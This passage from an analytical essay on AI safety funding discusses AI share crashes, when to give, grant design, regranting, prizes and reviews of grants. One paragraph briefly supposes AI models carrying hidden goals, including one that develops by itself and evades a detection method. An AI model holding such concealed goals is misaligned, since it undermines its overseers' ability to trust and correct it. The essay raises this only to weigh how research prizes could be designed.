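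This describes the future better than the present, because most AI safety money still comes from the Facebook fortune. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, also invests heavily in AI, so any of that fortune still in Meta shares would probably lose value in a crash too.

A crash might also slow AI development and so reduce how much money AI safety needs, depending on why the shares fell.

| Why AI shares fall | Likely effect on AI development | Need for safety work |
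|---|---|---|
| Progress disappoints investors | Slower, with less money for data centres | Probably lower |
| Governments restrict AI | Slower | Partly lower, but someone must check compliance |
| A cheaper rival takes customers | As fast or faster | No lower |
| A serious accident or security breach | Uncertain | Probably higher |
| Stock markets fall generally | Somewhat slower for a time | Slightly lower |

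The reply works well only in the first case and partly in the second. Prices can also move much faster than the technology. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $81.91 three trading days later, a fall of 16%, after dropping as low as $75.61 that day (Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). AI was presumably just as dangerous after the fall as before it. Even a long slump would leave existing models in use and finished data centres running.

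A fall in AI shares could stop new grants entirely, even in a field that depends on them only moderately. For example, a field that spends 100 units a year on four-year grants starts each year with 75 units already promised. If half its budget comes from AI shares and those shares lose 60% of their value, the budget falls to 70 units. Unless the funders have savings, they cannot pay for the grants they have already promised, let alone make new ones.

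### How AI safety differs from the older causes

The comparison with HIV is weakest on crowding out, because most of the HIV research on it measures how finance ministries respond to aid, and foundations have no finance ministry. A foundation can leave a field within days, but it can also save money for later, which a government agency often cannot do.

AI safety also has no patients who need daily medication, so a sudden stop in funding would not kill identifiable people within months. The immediate harm would therefore be smaller than in HIV. But the field could not count on the protection that HIV treatment received in 2025, because nobody could point to people who would die if, for example, an interpretability laboratory closed.

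AI safety is also a much smaller field, which makes competition for staff worse and a single funder's mistakes more important. A few hundred new researchers could change it completely, but would make little difference to African health care.

People in AI safety agree much less about what works. Campos and Schiff point out that a catastrophe that has never happened gives no feedback. Some grants may also have made the danger worse. HIV programmes sometimes wasted money on prevention that did not work, but nobody seriously thought their drugs were spreading the virus. In AI safety, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped to speed up AI development, while defenders say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports the AI safety community, shut down one of its main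 programmes because of serious doubts about whether it was doing good or harm.

The older surges also offer no close match for the donors' conflict of interest. The Bezos Earth Fund is perhaps the nearest, since its money comes from Amazon, a large emitter. But Amazon could thrive under strict emissions limits, while a long pause in AI development would threaten most of Anthropic's value. The evidence on mission drift from HIV and climate can show that funders shape a field, but not how far a field will go in criticising the source of its money.

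Finally, AI safety may have little time, if its donors are right about how soon AI will transform the world. Slow growth protects a field from the kind of slump that followed the doubling of the NIH's budget, but that protection is worth less if the most dangerous period comes before the slump would. A donor who is confident that the next five years will decide the outcome can reasonably accept a collapse after that. But if the donor is wrong about the date, the field will have spent its savings and lost many of its people by the time the dangerous period arrives.

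## What AI safety funders can do

Nobody knows when the most dangerous period in AI will come, but AI safety will probably have much more money once Anthropic's staff can sell or give away their shares in spring 2027. Donors can use this expected increase to help decide when to give. They can also write grants that are less vulnerable to funding cuts, and they can let more people choose the recipients.

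### Giving before the surge

A donation should do more good when a charity has little other money. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. Someone with $200,000 to give could give it all this year or half each year. Giving the second $100,000 this year would increase the charity's money for the year by 9%, while giving it next year would increase that year's money by 1%. Organisations also take time to grow, so early money is especially useful if it prepares them to use later money.

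Kaufman regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, and was considering giving from his savings to avoid repeating the mistake. He thought the argument for giving early could fail if Anthropic collapsed or took years to list its shares, or if its staff preferred other causes. Now that Anthropic has listed, the biggest doubt is probably which causes its staff will choose.

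Alexander Berger similarly said in the Asterisk debate that donors who already have cash should "probably try to spend faster". If much more money is coming, fewer of today's best opportunities will still need funding later. Coefficient Giving, which Berger runs, is also trying to build organisations that can take larger sums when other donors arrive.

A simple model shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose that each doubling of the field's yearly funding, F, adds the same amount of value. Total value is then ln F, and one more dollar is worth 1/F. Set F at 1 today, and suppose it has an 80% chance of being 10 next year and a 20% chance of still being 1. Compared with a dollar given now, a dollar kept until next year is worth

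0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

A donor would have to multiply the money about 3.6 times in a year to make waiting worthwhile.

Once the surge arrives and F is at 10, a dollar spent immediately is worth only 0.1. If there is a 20% chance that F will fall back to 1 the next year, a dollar held in reserve is worth 0.28, by the same calculation as before. So the best plan in this model is to spend before the surge and save during it. Donors whose own shares cause the surge will find this hard, because they have little to give before it and much more afterwards.

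Funding is unlikely to grow tenfold from its level at the end of 2026, because part of the surge has already happened. The main AI safety funders expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026, up from $566 million in 2025. The highest estimate of new giving to AI safety, $4.4 billion a year, would make the field about 3.4 times as large as it is now. If that growth has the same 80% chance, a dollar next year would be worth 44 cents now. If new donors add only $0.5 billion, it would be worth 83 cents, and a donor who could earn more than about 20% on the money would do better to wait. Kaufman's argument is still right in direction, but its strength depends on how much of the new money goes to AI safety.

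### What could change the timing

The table applies the original model, with its tenfold surge, to some other assumptions.

| Situation | Value of a dollar spent now | Value of a dollar kept for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| During the surge, with the reserve in cash | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| During the surge, with the reserve in AI shares that lose 80% if funding falls back | 0.10 | 0.12 |
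| During the surge, with a 70% chance that next year is too late | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Short timelines weaken the case for reserves, because money can't help AI safety after a catastrophe. In the model, a donor should still keep a reserve for a year unless the chance that the money will come too late is above 64%, which is higher than most people would estimate for a single year. But the risk accumulates, so at 20% a year, a reserve has only a 33% chance of still being useful after five years, and spending at once becomes slightly better. This favours reserves that cover a year or two over large permanent endowments.

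*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much fuller model. In it, one funder controls all AI safety money and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, turns out well. Each year the funder divides its capital between research, influence over how AI develops, and savings. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts add little, the next ones add a lot, and the last ones add little again.

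With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for the inputs, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital a year during the 2020s. The highest rate applies if AGI is likely by about 2030 and hard to make safe. If AGI is equally hard to make safe but likely around 2050, the best rate is about 6%. Cook and Corlouer thought the field was then spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% in one of the cases with early AGI, but by less than 2% in the case where AGI came late and was hard to make safe.

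They published the model 18 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and cited FTX's foundation as an example of the funders with a crucial role. Capital kept growing in every growth scenario they tested, so the results are little help in deciding whether to save money in case funding collapses. They did find another use for savings. If people get a year's clear warning that AGI is coming, and the funder spends a fifth of its money in that year, the result is 56% better than with no warning. Somewhat surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also raised the optimal spending rate before the warning came.

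How much to save also depends on what the funder values. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that money left over after AGI arrives safely can still buy good things, which gives a funder an extra reason to save. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model lacks that reason because it cares only about whether AGI arrives safely.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, makes the strongest case for waiting. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he suggests that donors who invest well could multiply their money 10 to 100 times, and that they should spend most of it during the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve AI. By then, AI workers might do the jobs that are now hard to fill.

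Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks it should be 30–50%. Its best argument is that other donors own AI shares too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding. If everyone waits while AI shares rise tenfold, that donor's $10 billion might be 1% of a trillion dollars a year. The example assumes that all the expected AI wealth goes to the same causes, but the principle holds under logarithmic returns, where the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. If the donor's money and everyone else's both grow tenfold, the donor can give ten times as much, but each dollar does a tenth as much good, so the gift is worth the same as before.

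Manifund handles donations, so it has an interest in people giving sooner. The two sides' percentages overstate their disagreement. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and accepts that money spent now to prepare for larger giving may do the most good. He also worries that philanthropy might need years of real-world learning that AI labour can't speed up. Manifund thinks it does, since organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust. AI can already do much of the reading and analysis in grantmaking, but it is less clear that it could soon give a new organisation a reputation with legislators.

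Slow hiring makes early spending on people more valuable. Suppose the field can use at most 1.5 units next year. If 10 units arrive, an extra dollar achieves nothing, but raising the limit is valuable. A dollar spent on training now that lets the field use 50 cents more next year is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 1/1.5, or about 0.27, in addition to any good it does this year. A dollar saved until next year is worth 0.2, because it helps only if the surge does not come.

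What to fund early also depends on when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that detailed plans for using existing safety techniques matter most if AGI is near, while building a strong AI safety field in China matters more if it is further away. A donor who is unsure of the timing can fund some of each, and people hired for urgent work can move to other problems if there is more time.

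### Selling AI shares early

A reserve held in AI shares may lose value just when the field needs it. In the table, most of the benefit of saving disappears if the shares lose 80% of their value in the same year that funding falls back, and all of it disappears if they lose 90%.

*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for people who own shares in leading AI companies, recommends that they sell and donate most of what they intend to give. It argues that AI safety donors already have too much of their wealth in a few companies. Very high returns are also most likely if AI advances quickly, in which case donors will wish they had spent sooner. Someone who wants to stay invested in AI can at least swap shares in one company for shares in several.

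One reader of the essay objected that donors will be wiser in a year. In their example, giving a dollar to today's favourite project does as much good as giving the same project $1.70 next year. But the donor may have found a better project by then, so $1.40 that could go to any project would be just as good. The donor should therefore wait if the shares will probably return more than 40%, rather than more than 70%. The objection is sound, but people also learn by making grants, and a donor who waits alone learns mainly from the grants that others make.

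As Berger pointed out in the debate, donors can usually give shares directly to charity without paying capital gains tax, so it often makes sense to let the charity sell them. A donor-advised fund can also accept and sell the shares, but the money can then go only to charities, which rules out most lobbying. The essay therefore advises against these funds for anyone who might want to pay for political work.

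Staff whose shares are still locked up have fewer choices. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a workaround in 2025, when Anthropic was still private. An outside donor with cash would fund the charity immediately and take over the financial interest in an employee's shares, collecting the proceeds once the shares could be sold. Anthropic was not very interested and was setting up a different scheme. The current lockup may forbid such swaps, and it ends in a few months, so they would achieve little now. The idea could be more useful at other private companies.

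### Grants that can survive a fall in funding

Most funders already know that a grant is safer for the recipient if it lasts several years and the recipient decides how to spend it. An organisation can then offer people stable jobs, save some of the money and change its plans without asking permission. Manifund (2025) complained in a talk that AI safety grants are often slow and restrictive, and that funders set them by what the work costs instead of what it is worth. A group that covers only its costs cannot build up savings. MacKenzie Scott's recipients, who got large unrestricted gifts, roughly doubled their reserves, although they were already strong organisations.

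Even a multi-year grant can leave a group financially vulnerable. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and other training, received $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. When the grant ends, Kairos will have far more salaries to pay than when it began. A group growing this fast needs to know whether its grant will be renewed at least six months before the money runs out, or its best people will start looking for other jobs.

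Funders need reserves of their own. In the earlier example, a funder's yearly income falls from 100 units to 70 when it has already promised 75 in four-year grants. With 22.5 units in reserve, less than a quarter of one year's budget, it could keep every promise and still make half its usual number of new grants. It would draw 17.5 units in the first year and 5 in the second, and by the third its income would cover its spending. If the reserve were in AI shares that had lost 60% of their value, the funder would have needed about 56 units at the start to have 22.5 left.

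Giving grantees notice before ending support is also fairly cheap. A funder could promise every group it stops supporting a final grant worth six months' spending. In the same example, 25 grants end each year. If the funder renews 15, final grants for the other ten cost 5 units, or 5% of its budget. The HIV record suggests this would be worth the money, because the gradual tightening of funding in 2011 left time to protect essential services and the sudden freeze in 2025 did not. Funders can also warn everyone at once. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient did this in global health, when it described an increase in its funding for GiveWell's recommended charities as a one-off surge and not a new baseline.

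A donor's promise to give notice before ending funding offers little protection if the donor may go bankrupt. FTX's grantees would have been better off receiving a small sum of honestly earned money than a promise of a large one. Paying the whole grant at the start removes this risk, but the funder then cannot withhold money from a recipient who wastes it. In Uganda, the Global Fund lost less to mismanagement because it paid in instalments. A donor can largely avoid both problems by giving the whole sum to an independent charity, which then pays the recipient in instalments.

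### Growth in stages

Funders can also hold back money for growth until an organisation shows that it can use the money. Suppose a new group wants $100 million and has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the funder pays $25 million first and the rest only if the group succeeds, it spends $62.5 million on average and saves $75 million whenever the group fails. This works only if the funder can recognise failure, which the Global Fund often could not do.

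Coefficient Giving has been moving towards larger first grants. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Coefficient's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from this year. It has also shortened its investigations and let grantmakers close to the work make more of the decisions.

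Speed matters in AI safety funding. If the next three years are decisive, a four-month review takes a ninth of that time, and a researcher who might have accepted a job in January may have taken another by May. But some safeguards cause little or no delay. A funder can decide on a small first grant within days and check the group while it works. Reserves and final grants do not slow a decision. Slower safeguards, such as outside reviews, make the most sense for very large grants, where a mistake can shape the whole field.

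Milestones can also push people towards work that produces quick results. Rob Reich, Berger's opponent in the debate, thinks that funders who demand measurable results within a year give up philanthropy's main advantage, its ability to take risks over a long period. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, gives the example of Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme from 1932. Weaver put about 80% of the programme's budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades. In the first five years, many of the key experiments barely worked or never took place. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel Prize winners, 15 of whom had received Rockefeller money.

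Weaver's success shows that patient funding can work, but FreakTakes chose him because he succeeded. Some equally patient funders probably backed fields that produced little, and they rarely get written about. The 15 prizes are also less impressive than they look, because when one foundation funds much of a young field, most of the field's future stars will have received its money. For AI safety, the example supports making long grants more than putting nearly all the money into one idea. Funders can use early milestones to check whether a group has hired good people and learned from its first experiments, without requiring a breakthrough.

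### More people to choose grants

The shortage of people who can judge grants may soon get worse. Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams. Coefficient wants people to apply, but staff numbers also point to a shortage. Manifund counts 70 full-time staff on AI safety at Coefficient and two at the OpenAI Foundation. Expected giving for 2026 works out to about $14 million per person at Coefficient and $125 million per person at the OpenAI Foundation.

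More staff would cost very little compared with the grants. If a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, Coefficient's 70 grantmakers cost $21 million, or about 2% of what they give away. Slightly better grant choices would justify that expense. Good evaluators are scarcer than the money to pay them, because the people who understand the research could often be doing it themselves. Funders can take on trainees to work beside experienced grantmakers, or recruit people who have made grants in science or global health and teach them about AI. Either approach will take a year or more, so it is best to start before the money arrives.

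New donors may not want to hire many staff. Reich says that rich people in Silicon Valley typically want to be effective, give everything away in their lifetimes and avoid a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. His solution is to give through organisations that already have the staff, such as Coefficient. Coefficient now has about 180 people across all its causes, and the Gates Foundation, which also meant to stay small, has well over a thousand.

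A large donor can spread the work further through regranting, which means giving budgets to several people who know different parts of the field and letting each make grants without asking the others. A regranter may find a researcher in Warsaw or Seoul whom no large funder has met. But regranters also tend to fund people they know, and they cost money. If a donation passes through two intermediaries that each keep 5%, about 90% of it reaches the recipient. The second intermediary is still worth using if it chooses better projects, but the combined choices must be at least 11% better to make up for both fees.

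Regranting protects a field from a single funder's mistakes only if the regranters disagree. American climate foundations pooled much of their money in one regranting organisation and ended up with one plan for a carbon cap. Berger expects new AI donors to defer to groups like Coefficient well under half the time, which should leave room for other views. A donor could help by giving separate budgets to a critic of the AI companies, a technical researcher and someone with experience in government, without asking them to agree.

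Similarly, donors without AI shares are valuable because they have no financial interest in how far AI safety groups restrain the companies. They can concentrate on work that AI company employees are less likely to support. Shareholders can also give up control of their money. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed irrevocable gifts to independent foundations with written constitutions, which would protect donors' plans if they later changed their minds. Such a foundation would avoid the conflict of interest only if it sold its AI shares and chose its own trustees. Few donors would accept both conditions, and nobody has tested whether such foundations would fund different work.

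### Paying for results

A funder that offers a prize or an advance market commitment does not have to pick the winner beforehand, and pays nothing if nobody succeeds. A prize rewards whoever solves a set problem. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product from any supplier that meets a set standard.

The Center for Global Development (CGD) cites a pneumococcal vaccine commitment of $1.5 billion that began in 2009. Five governments contributed $1.45 billion and the Gates Foundation $50 million. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. In climate, the payments company Stripe leads Frontier, a commitment now worth $1.8 billion to pay for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air.

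The lives saved measure the vaccines' total effect, not how much the commitment added to it. Companies had already developed vaccines of this kind for rich countries, so the commitment mainly gave them a reason to build more capacity and supply poor countries at a lower price. This case is weaker evidence that a commitment can bring about a new invention. Frontier is a better test of that, but large-scale carbon removal is still some way off.

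Prizes would be harder to use in AI safety than in health, because a funder has to define success in advance. A health agency can test a vaccine on people and count infections. An AI safety funder could offer $50 million for a method that finds hidden goals in AI models, and ask a separate team to build models with such goals for the test. But a method might find every planted goal and still miss one that developed by itself in a much more capable model. Prizes suit narrower problems better, such as building a device that shows whether someone has tampered with an AI chip. Even for these problems, competitors have to pay for years of work before they know whether they have won, which favours companies over small research groups.

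Only a handful of advance market commitments have followed the one for vaccines. They are large and slow to design, and few institutions can run them. CGD proposes a permanent body to write the contracts, hold the money and arrange independent checks. CGD also has $10–12 billion worth of proposals ready for donors, covering pandemics, global health, American health costs and climate, but none for AI safety. AI safety funders would have to begin by defining what the commitment would buy. Meanwhile, the money could sit in safe investments. The commitment would therefore also fit the advice to save during a surge, as long as the funder sets the cash aside and does not rely on the future value of its shares.

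### Shared resources and failed grants

Funders would be less likely to overlook shared resources, such as common formats for test results, if they set aside a fixed share of their budgets for them. Five percent of the main funders' expected giving in 2026 would be about $93 million, enough for more than a thousand grants the size of the one Founders Pledge made for a common test format. There may not be that many good proposals, so the share should probably start below 5% and rise.

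Experience in the older causes partly supports this idea but also shows its risks. Budget rules protected money for HIV treatment and prevention, but the abstinence rule forced teams to fund a method that did not seem to work. A set share is safer if funders tie it to a purpose, leave the method open, and review it every few years. Someone also needs to defend it. Congress repeatedly took money from the Prevention and Public Health Fund, and a foundation's board could do the same to a set share whenever a more exciting project came along.

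Published reviews of failed grants would help new donors avoid old mistakes, especially in a field where results take long to appear. Before making each large grant, a grantmaker would write down what the grant should achieve and what would count as failure. Two or three years later, someone outside the organisation would compare the result with the prediction and publish the findings. In its reply to MacAskill, Manifund makes a related argument for giving early, that funders can learn only from grants they have already made.

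The main drawback of public grant reviews is that they can make grantees less honest. A group that expects a public verdict may promise less or hide its problems, and a small organisation may not survive a bad review from its largest donor. Funders could begin with their own errors, such as good applicants they rejected, and review a random sample of grants so that being reviewed does not look like an accusation. They should also include grants that seemed to succeed, because a funder that studies only failures cannot tell which of its habits caused them.

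### The options compared

The ratings in the table show how strong the evidence is that each option would work in AI safety, so an option that addresses a serious problem can still have a low rating.

| Option | Effect it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give before the surge | Limits on absorption | Moderate: several models agree, but the size of the surge is uncertain |
| Keep cash reserves during the surge | Collapse | Moderate: earlier collapses did clear damage, but few studies test reserves |
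| Sell AI shares early | Collapse | Strong for lowering risk, weak for increasing the total good done |
| Multi-year unrestricted grants | Collapse, mission drift | Moderate: MacKenzie Scott's recipients did well, but she chose strong groups |
| Notice and final grants | Collapse | Moderate: HIV services coped better with slow cuts than with sudden ones |
| Growth in stages | Limits on absorption | Mixed: instalments limited losses in Uganda, but the Global Fund often could not judge results |
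| Train more evaluators | Limits on absorption | Moderate: Coefficient grew quickly with little apparent loss of quality, by its own account |
| Several independent regranters | Mission drift | Weak: climate shows the danger of a single plan, but not that regranters prevent it |
| Prizes and advance market commitments | Limits on absorption | Moderate for vaccines, none yet for AI safety |
| Donors without AI shares | Mission drift | Weak: the conflict of interest is clear, but nobody has measured its effect on grants |
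| A set share for basic capacity | Neglect of unglamorous work | Mixed: budget rules protected HIV money, but Congress raided a general health fund |
| Published reviews of failed grants | Poor choices during fast growth | Weak: a sensible idea that few funders have tried |
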